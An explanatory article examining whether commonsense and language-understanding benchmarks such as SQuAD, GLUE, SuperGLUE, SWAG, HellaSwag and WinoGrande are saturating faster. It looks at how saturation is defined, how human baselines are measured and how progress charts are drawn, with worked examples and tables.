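# How fast commonsense and language-understanding benchmarks saturate: the measurements

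## Human baselines and the meanings of saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Commonsense benchmarks contain items that need everyday knowledge of people and objects. Natural language understanding (NLU) benchmarks test reading comprehension, inference between sentences and similar skills. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when systems have improved enough to match people on it, or when their scores are too close together for the test to rank them. A common claim is that the time from release to saturation is shrinking. Checking this claim requires a release date, a saturation date and, hardest to settle, a rule for deciding when saturation occurred.

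### What the items look like

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, gave systems the start of a short scene and four possible endings, one written by a person and three by a language model. An invented item in that style:

> A man fills a kettle, sets it on the stove and lights the burner. After a few minutes it starts to whistle. He
> (a) folds the whistle and puts it away with the towels.
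> (b) turns off the flame and pours the water over a tea bag.
> (c) lights the kettle again and hangs it out to dry.
> (d) stirs the burner until the stove is sweet.

In the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of 273 expert-written problems, the task is to identify what a pronoun refers to. In the invented sentence "Nora lent Priya an umbrella because she had forgotten hers", "she" is Priya. Changing "forgotten hers" to "brought two" makes "she" Nora. Choosing correctly takes knowledge of why people lend umbrellas, because the grammar allows either reading. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) scaled the idea up to 44,000 problems, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Among NLU benchmarks, GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE each average the scores from a collection of tasks, while the task in SQuAD is to find the phrase in a Wikipedia paragraph that answers a question.

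Researchers can fine-tune a system for such a test, by training it further on the benchmark's own training set, or test it few-shot, with only a handful of examples in its prompt. When Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on WinoGrande, it scored 79.1% with about 41,000 training items and 50.4%, about chance, with 160. GPT-4 later scored 87.5% few-shot, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), against 94% for people. Fine-tuning also teaches a system the quirks of a dataset. When Zellers and colleagues trained and tested the model BERT on SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, with the scenes removed, it still picked the right ending 74.8% of the time. Saturation dates for fine-tuned and few-shot systems therefore measure different things, even on the same benchmark.

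### Four definitions, four dates

The field has no agreed definition of saturation, as Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues point out in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). In many charts, a benchmark counts as saturated once a system scores at or above its human baseline, the score that a sample of people obtained on it. Other studies use a plateau, a flattening of the best score over time, whatever its cause. A simpler method is to choose a score in advance, say 90%, and record when a system passes it. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as a loss of discrimination between the leading systems, whose scores are so close that chance could explain the differences and are near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. They call a tie at a low score stagnation, since a new kind of system may break it.

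Take an invented benchmark with 1,000 test items and a human baseline of 88%.

| Months after release | Best score (%) | Fifth-best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 45 |
| 6 | 75 | 61 |
| 12 | 86 | 72 |
| 18 | 89 | 80 |
| 24 | 91 | 85 |
| 30 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| 36 | 93.4 | 91.5 |
| 42 | 93.6 | 92.6 |

A system passes the human baseline at month 18 and a fixed mark of 90% at month 24. At month 36, the benchmark stops reliably distinguishing the top five systems, because only 1.9 points separate first from fifth, and with 1,000 items two equally good systems can easily score about 2 points apart by chance. If a plateau means a gain of less than one point in a year, it arrives at month 42, though in hindsight the curve appears to bend around month 30. The benchmark therefore took between 18 and 42 months to saturate, depending on the definition.

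Scores can also plateau far below human level, and the plateau can be brief. When Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance on WNLI, the Winograd task in GLUE, at 95.9%, no system had beaten the strategy of always giving the most common answer, which scored some 30 points lower. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that within months researchers had found a way to generate extra training data and raised the best score to 90.4%.

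### Headroom and censoring

How long a benchmark lasts depends partly on its headroom, the gap between the best system score at release and the human baseline (30 points in the invented case). Benchmark makers have considerable control over this gap. For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier to spot machine-written endings and replaced the ones it caught, which lowered system scores. Wang and colleagues dropped candidate tasks on which BERT came close to people or beat them, including a paraphrase test where BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. When headroom is small, systems can reach human level quickly even at an ordinary rate of progress, so a run of short benchmark lifetimes is weak evidence of acceleration unless one also knows the starting gaps.

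Benchmarks that have not yet saturated have no finished lifetime to measure, a problem called censoring. Suppose five benchmarks appear in the same year and last one, two, three, six and eight years. Their average lifetime is four years, but a researcher who checks four years after their release finds only three finished cases and reports an average of two. Censoring distorts comparisons across release years even more. In a count made in 2026, a benchmark from 2016 can contribute any lifetime up to ten years, but one from 2024 can contribute only if it lasted about two years or less. The average finished lifetime would therefore be shorter for newer benchmarks even if saturation had not sped up.

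### How researchers made the baselines

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traces where the human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD came from. For six of SuperGLUE's ten datasets (eight scored tasks and two diagnostic sets), the benchmark's makers hired crowdworkers at an average of $23.75 an hour, trained them on up to 30 examples with answers, and took a majority vote of five workers on each item. They sampled 100 test items per task, except on the Winograd task, where workers answered all 146.

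The other four baselines came from earlier papers, each with its own method. For RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, five workers paid $17 an hour voted on each of 500 items. Crowdworkers on ReCoRD, a reading test based on news articles, earned $3.60. For WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, annotators worked alone on sets of 100 items, and the 80% baseline is the average of their individual scores.

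Majority voting usually gives a higher human baseline than averaging individual scores. If each of five workers is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. In practice, workers tend to make mistakes on the same confusing items, so the gain is smaller, but a majority vote would probably have put the WiC baseline above 80%. A majority-vote baseline measures the accuracy of a small group, which is harder for a model to match than that of a typical person.

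The human baseline for SQuAD 1.1 uses a single annotator's answer to each question. *SQuAD* (2016) collected at least three answers to each test question, treated the second as the human prediction and scored it against the others. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, a measure of word overlap. Most mismatches concerned where a phrase begins and ends, which a fine-tuned system can learn from the training set. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, says this method probably underestimates human performance and instead uses a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. *FQuAD* (2020), which introduced a French counterpart, treated each of three answers in turn as the human prediction and averaged the results.

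The human baseline for SQuAD 1.1 also varies by source. *NewsQA* (2016) reports two figures: 90.5 F1, which SQuAD's creators obtained on the development set, and 80.7, calculated by a different method. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) uses 91.22. The lowest and highest figures differ by more than ten points, enough to considerably change the date when models are considered to have passed the human baseline.

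| Benchmark | Items people answered | How answers became a score | Human baseline | Best system at release | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | full test set | one answer against the others | 86.8 | 51.0 | 35.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 100 | majority of five | 88.9 | 55.9 | 33.0 |
| HellaSwag | 400 | majority of five | 95.6 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| WinoGrande | full test set | majority of three | 94.0 | 79.1 | 14.9 |
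| SuperGLUE (average) | from 100 to 10,000, depending on the task | majority of five on five of the eight tasks | 89.8 | 71.5 | 18.3 |

### Sampling error

A human baseline measured on 100 items is noisy. If people answer a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen items correctly, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 90% on 100 items, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%. The human score in *CommonsenseQA* (2018), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about everyday concepts, has an error of this size. For HellaSwag's human score, measured on 400 items, the error is about one point.

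A difference of three percentage points in the human baseline can change the date at which systems reach human level. In the invented history above, that date is month 12 with a baseline of 85%, month 18 with 88%, and month 24 with 91%. On BoolQ, the yes/no questions in SuperGLUE, people scored 89.0% and the best system that Declerck and colleagues list scored 92.4%. That 3.4-point lead is barely more than one standard error of the human score.

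Workers got 100 out of 100 on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event. The formula then gives an error of zero, although a group with a true accuracy of 97% would also get all 100 right about one time in twenty. Taken literally, this baseline requires a system to make no mistakes, so a score of 99.4% counts as below human level.

### Other objections, and a defence

On seven of SuperGLUE's ten sets, people answered only a sample of the items that systems faced, as little as 3% on BoolQ. Declerck and colleagues regard this difference as the most glaring problem. It seems less serious than it sounds, because a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the score on the full set. Testing people on fewer items adds the sampling error calculated above but doesn't systematically lower their scores.

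Label errors are more serious, because they probably bias the comparison. In one BoolQ item the official answer is that a redback spider bite can kill, although the passage reports no deaths directly due to bites since an antivenom appeared in 1956. A person who reads carefully would be marked wrong, while a fine-tuned system may have learned how the dataset's makers tend to label such cases. Declerck and colleagues also gave six WiC items to 25 participants at a conference in Copenhagen, and on three of them most participants disagreed with the official label. Six items are too few to estimate an error rate, and the same three appear in the paper's list of problematic cases, so the items were hardly a random sample.

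Nangia and Bowman tested the same idea on a larger scale. On the GLUE items where all five workers agreed, the gap between people and BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. That fits the view that ambiguous items and unclear guidelines hurt people more than systems, though selecting items by human agreement tends to raise human scores anyway. Commonsense benchmarks may have a more basic problem than mistakes in the answer key. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), which draws on 2,046 people's judgements about 4,407 everyday statements, treats common sense as agreement with others plus the ability to predict what they believe, a definition under which some items have no single right answer.

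Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may also have lowered scores, but they did not test this. Other practices raise human scores. For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three workers answered it correctly and it met other conditions, and they discarded 32% of what they had collected. For HellaSwag, rewriting and selecting items raised human accuracy on the video-caption portion from 60% to 94%. We therefore can't assume that every human baseline is too low or that every date for reaching human level is too early.

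The cheap human baselines suited their first purpose. Nangia and Bowman wanted to know whether GLUE had headroom left, and they called their baseline a conservative estimate. If hurried non-experts with 20 practice examples still beat the best system, there is headroom, and a better-trained group would only strengthen that conclusion. The same estimate is a poor threshold for human-level performance. On GLUE's grammar task, these crowdworkers scored 66.4, linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3, and the best system scored 65.4, so the choice of people alone could decide when machines "reach human level". Declerck and colleagues write that without fair tests, nobody can claim that people are still better either.

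### Recent proposals

Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation because, citing Wei and colleagues (2025), they say such baselines are often unavailable or inconsistently measured. They add that systems may remain distinguishable after they outperform people, as in the invented example at month 18.

Others want to fix the human baselines. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, evaluators should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, the test conditions and any differences from the AI's test. The objection that people and AI systems are scored on different test sets is easy to meet in practice. In *RAIL* (2026), an audio benchmark, 24 people answered overlapping portions of a 640-item sample, and the comparison uses the systems' scores on those same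 640 items.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tasks, instructions and tools that a system receives to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, along with the uncertainty in that estimate. Under this scheme a benchmark has no single date when human level is reached, because a system might pass the median adult in one year and the 99th percentile some years later.

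## Charts of AI scores against the human baseline

Much of the case for faster saturation goes back to one widely reused chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). It plots scores over time on six benchmarks: MNIST (recognising handwritten digits), Switchboard (transcribing conversations), ImageNet (classifying photographs), SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE. The scores are scaled so that every benchmark starts at −1 and human performance is 0. Kiela and colleagues conclude that models used to take decades to pass people on a benchmark and now routinely do so within a few years. They add that GLUE saturated within a year, although its makers had thought it beyond the methods of the time.

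The evidence that progress sped up is thin. Only handwriting and speech recognition took more than a decade, so "decades" describes at most two of the six benchmarks. The three older tests use images and speech, while the three newer ones use text. The whole field may have sped up, or text benchmarks may have happened to appear when systems were nearly ready for them. Six lines are too few to tell which, and Kiela and colleagues don't fit a trend to them.

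Kiela and colleagues also chose the benchmarks by hand, describing them only as popular. Systems had already outscored people on all six, so the censoring problem may affect the chart. The chart leaves out Adversarial NLI, a 2020 inference benchmark whose items people wrote to fool a model. Kiela and colleagues themselves report that models scoring above 90% on earlier inference tests could not get past 50% on its second and third rounds.

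None of this does much to weaken Kiela and colleagues' argument for Dynabench, a platform on which people keep writing new items that a current model gets wrong, and other people check them. Kiela and colleagues needed only to show that fixed benchmarks saturate, and several popular ones had done so within a few years of release. They also warn that models scoring above the human baseline still fail on simple examples, so they don't treat passing it as proof of human-level language ability.

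### The 2023 update

In *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a post for the company Contextual AI, Kiela and three co-authors called the old plot "hopelessly outdated" and drew a new one. They also gave the formula. A score *X* becomes

(*X* − human) / |starting baseline − human|

where the starting baseline is the best baseline result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The formula assumes that higher scores are better. With an error rate, the usual measure in speech recognition, it would put the starting point at +1, so the plotters presumably flipped the sign for Switchboard.

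The update added six benchmarks: SuperGLUE, HellaSwag, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) lists them along with the original six. Kiela and his co-authors describe HellaSwag as "basically solved" and say that only BIG-Bench Hard still had a relatively large gap to human performance. They also write that SuperGLUE saturated even faster than GLUE, which is wrong if saturation means passing the human baseline.

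By 2023 researchers were often testing models few-shot instead of fine-tuning them, which the co-authors say made the newer curves slightly less steep. The flatter curves may therefore reflect this change in testing rather than an end to acceleration. After laying the new curves over the old figure, the co-authors find that benchmarks still go from introduction to solution at a very different rate than "before the AI revolution". The overlay adds only recent benchmarks, so the evidence for the earlier, slower rate still comes from the same few image and speech tests.

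### The AI Index scale

The charts in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, published annually by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) as the AI Index, use a different scale. They show each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means that a model scored 5% higher than people. Wang and colleagues plotted GLUE scores in much the same way in 2019, with human performance at 1.0.

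The same SuperGLUE score can look very different on the two scales. The launch score was 71.5 and the human baseline was 89.8, a gap of 18.3 points. The launch score is therefore −18.3/18.3 = −1 on the Dynabench scale and 71.5/89.8, or about 80%, on the AI Index scale. A later system that scored 80 would be at (80 − 89.8)/18.3 = −0.54 on the Dynabench scale, having closed slightly less than half of the gap. On the AI Index scale it would be at 89%, which looks close to human performance.

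| SuperGLUE score | What it represents | Dynabench scale | AI Index scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.1 | always giving the most common answer | −2.33 | 52% |
| 71.5 | best baseline at launch | −1.00 | 80% |
| 80.0 | an invented later system | −0.54 | 89% |
| 89.8 | human baseline | 0.00 | 100% |
| 90.3 | DeBERTa, a Microsoft model | +0.03 | 101% |

On the AI Index scale, even a system that always gives the most common answer gets more than half of the human score. The Dynabench scale depends on how much effort the benchmark's makers put into their baselines. Wang and colleagues' 71.5 came from a BERT model with extra training on related datasets, and BERT without that training averaged 69.0. If they had reported only the 69.0, the invented system's score of 80 would become −0.47 on the Dynabench scale.

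Both choices affect how steep a line looks before it crosses the human baseline, but not the date when it crosses. HellaSwag had 48.3 points of headroom, far more than SuperGLUE. The table below compares the two benchmarks in two invented cases, one in which both take two years to reach human level and one in which both gain 10 points a year.

| Invented case | Scale | SuperGLUE, rise per year | HellaSwag, rise per year |
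|---|---|---|---|
| Both take two years | Dynabench | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both take two years | AI Index | 10 percentage points | 25 percentage points |
| Both gain 10 points a year | Dynabench | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Both gain 10 points a year | AI Index | 11 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

On the Dynabench scale, every line rises exactly one unit to reach human level, so a line that is twice as steep belongs to a benchmark that lasted half as long. This scale hides headroom. In the second case, systems improve equally fast on both benchmarks, yet SuperGLUE's line is more than twice as steep because its initial gap to the human baseline was smaller. The AI Index scale is better for judging whether systems are improving faster, because it shows headroom as a lower or higher starting point and its slopes stay close to the raw rate of improvement.

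A chart with one point per year can't distinguish a benchmark that lasted 13 months from one that lasted 23. The first point may also come well after launch. SuperGLUE appeared in May 2019, so the best score of 2019 could include seven months of progress, and the 80% in the worked example may not appear on the chart.

### What the AI Index reported about saturation

Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* concluded that progress in language processing had begun to outpace the benchmarks. DeBERTa had scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, just above the human baseline of 89.8. The report noted that this lead was in the average score and didn't mean that systems beat people on every task.

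The same edition shows how long two benchmarks took to reach the human baseline. On SQuAD 1.1, the best score rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the baseline in September 2018, 25 months later. On SQuAD 2.0, it rose from 66.3 in May 2018 to 89.47, just above the baseline, in March 2019, 10 months later. This is better evidence of a speed-up than a steep line on a chart, because both gaps were about 23 points. But it is only one comparison, and the two benchmarks overlap. SQuAD 2.0 includes all of the roughly 100,000 questions in SQuAD 1.1, so developers had already had almost two years to practise on much of the material. The 25 months also slightly understate how long SQuAD 1.1 lasted, because the count starts at 67.75 and the best system at the benchmark's release had scored 51.0.

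Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) stated that "the speed at which benchmark saturation is being reached is increasing". The statement appears in a highlight on benchmark saturation, whose chart covers 23 benchmarks in vision, language, speech and reinforcement learning. The median change in the best score was 42.4% since a benchmark's launch and 4% over the last year. All but seven benchmarks improved by less than 5% over the last year.

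These numbers show that scores have leveled off, but not how long each benchmark took to get there. Going from the launch score to human level would be an improvement of 102% on HellaSwag, 26% on SuperGLUE and 19% on WinoGrande, however long it took. To show that saturation is speeding up, Stanford HAI would have had to compare how long older and newer benchmarks took to level off. A footnote warns against comparing improvements across benchmarks, because each has different parameters.

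Small yearly gains don't always mean that a test has little room left for improvement. On SST-5, where systems sort film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, the best score had levelled off at 59.8% after nine years, well below the top of the scale. The finding of a general plateau is more solid, and if anything the 2023 edition understates it. In Stanford HAI's interview *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), steering committee member Vanessa Parli explains that the team analysed some 50 benchmarks, published over 20 and left some out because they showed so little progress. These included SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0, which had no new best results. Counting such benchmarks would have lowered the median yearly gain further.

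In 2024, the AI Index team picked one benchmark for each of nine tasks and charted AI scores on them against the human baseline. It also listed 15 benchmarks from the previous edition that it would no longer feature, including SuperGLUE, SST-5 and aNLI, a commonsense test that involves choosing the most likely explanation for an event. Twelve of the 15 had shown no improvement since 2022. Stanford HAI attributes such stagnation either to a plateau in AI capabilities or to researchers moving on to harder problems, but a chart of the best scores doesn't show which explanation is right.

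The list of dropped benchmarks gives each one's year of introduction, but these years are not evidence that benchmark lifetimes are shrinking, because the team retired all the benchmarks in the same edition. Those introduced later were therefore younger when they were dropped. The oldest, a text summarisation test from 2003, had lasted 20 years by 2023, while SuperGLUE and aNLI, both from 2019, had lasted four.

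The editions also give different dates for when systems passed people. For SQuAD 1.1, the 2024 edition gives 2017 and the 2021 edition gives September 2018. For aNLI, the 2024 edition gives 2021, but the 2023 edition shows no system beating the human baseline until 2022. For visual question answering (VQA), the 2024 edition gives 2020, but the 2021 edition puts the best result in the 2020 challenge at 76.4%, against 80.8% for people. The SQuAD discrepancy might come from a different choice of human baseline, since published figures for it vary so much. An error of one year is large when the interval being measured is only two or three years.

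Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) makes the strongest statement so far: "Evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". It defines saturation as the point where a test no longer separates systems from one another, although its main chart still compares systems with people. Alongside this statement, it reports a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. That is fast progress, but a gain in points does not measure time to saturation. Later in the same chapter, Stanford HAI writes that harder tests "often remain useful for only a few years". Some tests may last months and others years, but the chapter does not count either kind, so the milder statement is safer to rely on.

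The 2026 chart includes little data on commonsense and language understanding. Of its 11 benchmarks, only SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0 are NLU benchmarks in the narrow sense, and both date from before 2020. It omits aNLI and a visual commonsense test, which were in the 2024 chart. Neither chart includes HellaSwag, WinoGrande or CommonsenseQA. The newer lines track science questions, mathematics, software engineering and computer use, so any recent acceleration they show is in those skills rather than in commonsense or language understanding.

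### Reuse of the Dynabench figure

Kiela and his co-authors noted in 2023 that scientists and publications had adopted their figure as a quick way to show accelerating progress. Our World in Data charts all 12 benchmarks on a scale from −100 to 0, with data that still end in 2023. It also labels each benchmark with a capability, such as "language understanding" for GLUE, "nuanced language interpretation" for SuperGLUE and "predictive reasoning" for HellaSwag. The labels help readers who have never heard of GLUE, but they can also lead readers to conclude from a line of benchmark scores that machines have overtaken people at understanding language, which is a much bigger claim.

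Max Roser used an earlier version of the chart in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) and cautioned in an endnote against overstating the faster development it shows in newer areas, because this depends partly on when researchers began comparing machines with people. If they had started testing language understanding much earlier, progress there would look much slower. This is probably the most important objection to reading a trend into the figure. A benchmark's record begins when it is released, and researchers tend to release a test when systems have some prospect of making progress on it. A speech benchmark from the early years of speech recognition covers the field's slow beginnings, whereas GLUE appeared in 2018, just before language models improved sharply.

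The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for policymakers, kept the six original curves and added MMLU, BIG-Bench and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It left out HellaSwag and SuperGLUE, so GLUE and the two SQuADs again represent language understanding. The caption claims only that on some recent benchmarks, models went from poor performance to surpassing people within a short time. This is more modest than the Dynabench paper's claim, and the chart supports it. The report also warns that some models had trained on benchmark solutions, and that experts disagree about how far scores reflect real understanding. The caption notes that the human subjects were often experts, but on GLUE they were crowdworkers with brief training. The zero line therefore represents different kinds of people on different benchmarks, and models can take longer to pass it on a newer test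 simply because the test's makers recruited more skilled people.

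## Time to human level, benchmark by benchmark

The table below lists benchmarks by release date, with the first score at or above the human baseline. It gives dates to the month where possible, because yearly data is too coarse for benchmarks that saturate within a year or two.

| Benchmark | Count starts | Human baseline | First system at or above it | Reached | Interval | How tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
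| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | August 2016 | 91.2 | leaderboard entry | September 2018 | 25 months | fine-tuned |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | XLNet, 88.4 | by June 2019 | about 14 months | fine-tuned |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | May 2018 | 89.5 | leaderboard entry, 89.5 | March 2019 | 10 months | fine-tuned |
| SWAG, one expert | August 2018 | 85.0 | BERT, just over 86 | October 2018 | 2 months | fine-tuned |
| SWAG, five annotators | August 2018 | 88.0 | not BERT | after October 2018 | over 2 months | fine-tuned |
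| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | DeBERTa, 90.3 | January 2021 | 20 months | fine-tuned |
| aNLI | 2019 | 92.9 | leaderboard entry | 2021 or 2022 | 2 or 3 years | fine-tuned |
| SimpleBench | autumn 2024 | 83.7 | Claude Fable 5.1, 86.6 | by September 2026 | about 2 years | prompt without examples |

The SQuAD counts start from the earliest scores in Stanford HAI's 2021 report. For GLUE, Wang and colleagues compared XLNet's 88.4 with the human average measured by Nangia and Bowman. The aNLI result is a range because two AI Index editions give different figures. The list omits CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the Winograd Schema Challenge because they lack firm dates, which leaves SWAG and aNLI as the only older commonsense tests.

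SWAG has two rows because *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) reports two human baselines. One expert scored 85%, and the combined answers of five crowdworkers scored 88%. BERT, released two months later, scored between the two. Models therefore took two months to reach the expert baseline, the shortest time to human level in the table. They took longer to reach the crowdworker baseline, but how much longer is unknown.

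Going down the table, the interval falls from 25 months to 2, then rises to 20 months or more. The fall isn't good evidence of acceleration, because the first four crossings (counting SWAG's expert baseline) all happened between September 2018 and June 2019, around the arrival of BERT and similar pretrained models. When one advance carries systems past every open benchmark at about the same time, the newest benchmark has the shortest interval simply because it appeared last. The benchmarks that appeared after that advance lasted longer. The table has too few rows for the rise to be good evidence of a slowdown, but it doesn't support a steady decline in the interval.

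The later rows also mix results from few-shot and fine-tuned systems. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost four years after WinoGrande, its few-shot score was still 6.5 points below the benchmark's human baseline. Counting only few-shot systems would therefore give WinoGrande a long time to human level, regardless of what fine-tuned systems had achieved by then.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

In a 2023 post for Contextual AI, Kiela and his co-authors defined saturation as state-of-the-art systems "starting to surpass human performance". By that definition, GLUE saturated in about 14 months and SuperGLUE in 20, so their claim that SuperGLUE saturated faster is wrong.

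Nangia and Bowman published GLUE's human average only in 2019, about a year after the benchmark appeared and shortly before XLNet passed that average, so for most of that period there was no overall human score to beat. SuperGLUE had one from the start. It also took longer to reach human level, as one would expect given that Wang and colleagues had excluded tasks on which BERT was already close to human performance.

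### Adversarial filtering

SWAG's short life is surprising at first, because its makers had taken unusual trouble to make it hard for machines. They introduced adversarial filtering, a procedure that discards whatever current models get right. In SWAG it worked on the wrong endings:

1. A language model wrote 1,023 different endings for each scene.
2. The researchers gave each scene a small set of these as wrong answers, split the scenes at random, and trained a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
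3. On the remaining 20%, they looked for wrong endings that the classifier easily rejected and swapped them for ones that it preferred to the real ending.
4. They repeated this with new splits until the classifier stopped getting worse. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance.

Crowdworkers then checked the surviving endings and removed gibberish. At release, people scored 88% and the best models less than 60%.

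The weak point was the classifier, which Zellers and colleagues built from four simple models that picked up on features such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. It removed the clues those models could detect, but BERT, a much stronger model, could use others. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), a case study of SWAG and the Winograd Schema Challenge, examined whether high scores on such tests show common sense. It found that SWAG's wrong endings still differed from the right ones in structure and quality.

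For HellaSwag, the same group used a stronger text generator, with BERT itself as the classifier. The gap at release grew from about 30 points to 48, and four years passed before Kiela and his co-authors called the benchmark "basically solved". Filtering against the best available model does seem to have delayed saturation. But BERT's low score at launch is partly a product of the procedure, which selected items that BERT got wrong. A later model with different weaknesses could gain some of those points without any more knowledge of the world. A gap created by filtering will therefore probably close sooner than an equally large gap created by hard questions.

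Zellers and colleagues concluded from what happened to SWAG that benchmarks for commonsense inference "cannot be static". They wanted benchmark makers to filter again whenever models improved. Under that plan, each version is expected to have a short lifetime and only has to last until the next.

### Headroom and pace

If scores rise at a steady rate, a benchmark's time to human level is

lifetime = headroom / yearly gain

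If scores rise 5 points a year, a 10-point gap to human level closes in two years and a 4-point gap in under ten months. For benchmarks with a known starting score, dividing the initial gap by the time taken to reach human level gives the pace.

| Benchmark | Gap at the start (points) | Interval (months) | Average gain (points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 23.5 | 25 | 11 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 23.2 | 10 | 28 |
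| SuperGLUE | 18.3 | 20 | 11 |
| SimpleBench | 42.0 | about 24 | 21 |

A yearly rate of improvement means little for SWAG, because BERT closed a gap of more than 25 points in one step.

Systems took about as long to reach human level on SimpleBench as on SuperGLUE, but they gained points nearly twice as fast on SimpleBench. At SuperGLUE's pace, closing the gap on SimpleBench would have taken almost four years. Progress can therefore speed up without benchmarks reaching human level sooner, if new benchmarks start with larger gaps between systems and humans.

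This comparison assumes that a point on one benchmark is worth as much as a point on another, which is doubtful. The last few points on a test are often the hardest to gain, and some tests have items of nearly equal difficulty, so systems go from failing most of them to passing most of them in one generation.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled this problem with a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on a single scale. Most of the team works at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They assume that

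score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the capability of the AI model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is a slope specific to the benchmark, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. A large α means that scores shoot up once a model comes within range. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so the researchers fixed it by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They then estimated everything else from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of them overlap.

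The formula also gives a better expression for lifetime. If capability grows by *g* units a year, the time needed to go from a starting score *s* to a human baseline *h* is

lifetime = [ln(*h*/(1 − *h*)) − ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))] / (α*g*)

Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 60% would take about 9 months and going from 80% to 90% about 18, although both gaps are ten points. Doubling the slope would halve both times. A benchmark can therefore saturate sooner because the gap is smaller, the slope is steeper or progress is faster. The time to saturation alone isn't enough to tell which of these was the cause, and Ho and colleagues warn that a quick succession of saturated benchmarks may mislead for this reason.

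They also looked directly for a change of pace. The best fit had a break in April 2024, with capability growing by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The rate rose by a factor of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2 for an acceleration. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, this increase would cut the time from 50% to 90% from about six years to about three. However, the test is prone to false positives, and in simulated data with no acceleration it detected one 38% of the time on average.

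In the same fit, newer benchmarks tend to be harder than older ones, though Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest ones, on which few models score well yet. If benchmark makers raise difficulty about as fast as models improve, benchmark lifetimes stay roughly constant.

The evidence for a speed-up has since become stronger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Three of the measures had accelerated:

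- Epoch's own index, which builds on the Rosetta Stone method;
- the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI systems complete half the time;
- a combined score on mathematics benchmarks.

Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though only about a year of its data predates reasoning models.

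This acceleration may not extend to commonsense and language understanding. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can train on the results. WinoGrande is part of the Rosetta Stone fit, but Ho and colleagues expect that strong reasoning models such as o1 and o3 would both score very highly on it, so it can't be used to detect a recent speed-up.

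### SimpleBench

SimpleBench, a newer test, fills some of this gap with a little over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them with a trick. In an invented example, a waiter carrying a full glass of water on a tray turns the tray upside down to read the label underneath, and the test-taker must say where the water is now. People without special training find such questions fairly easy. Each question has six options, and a model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page.

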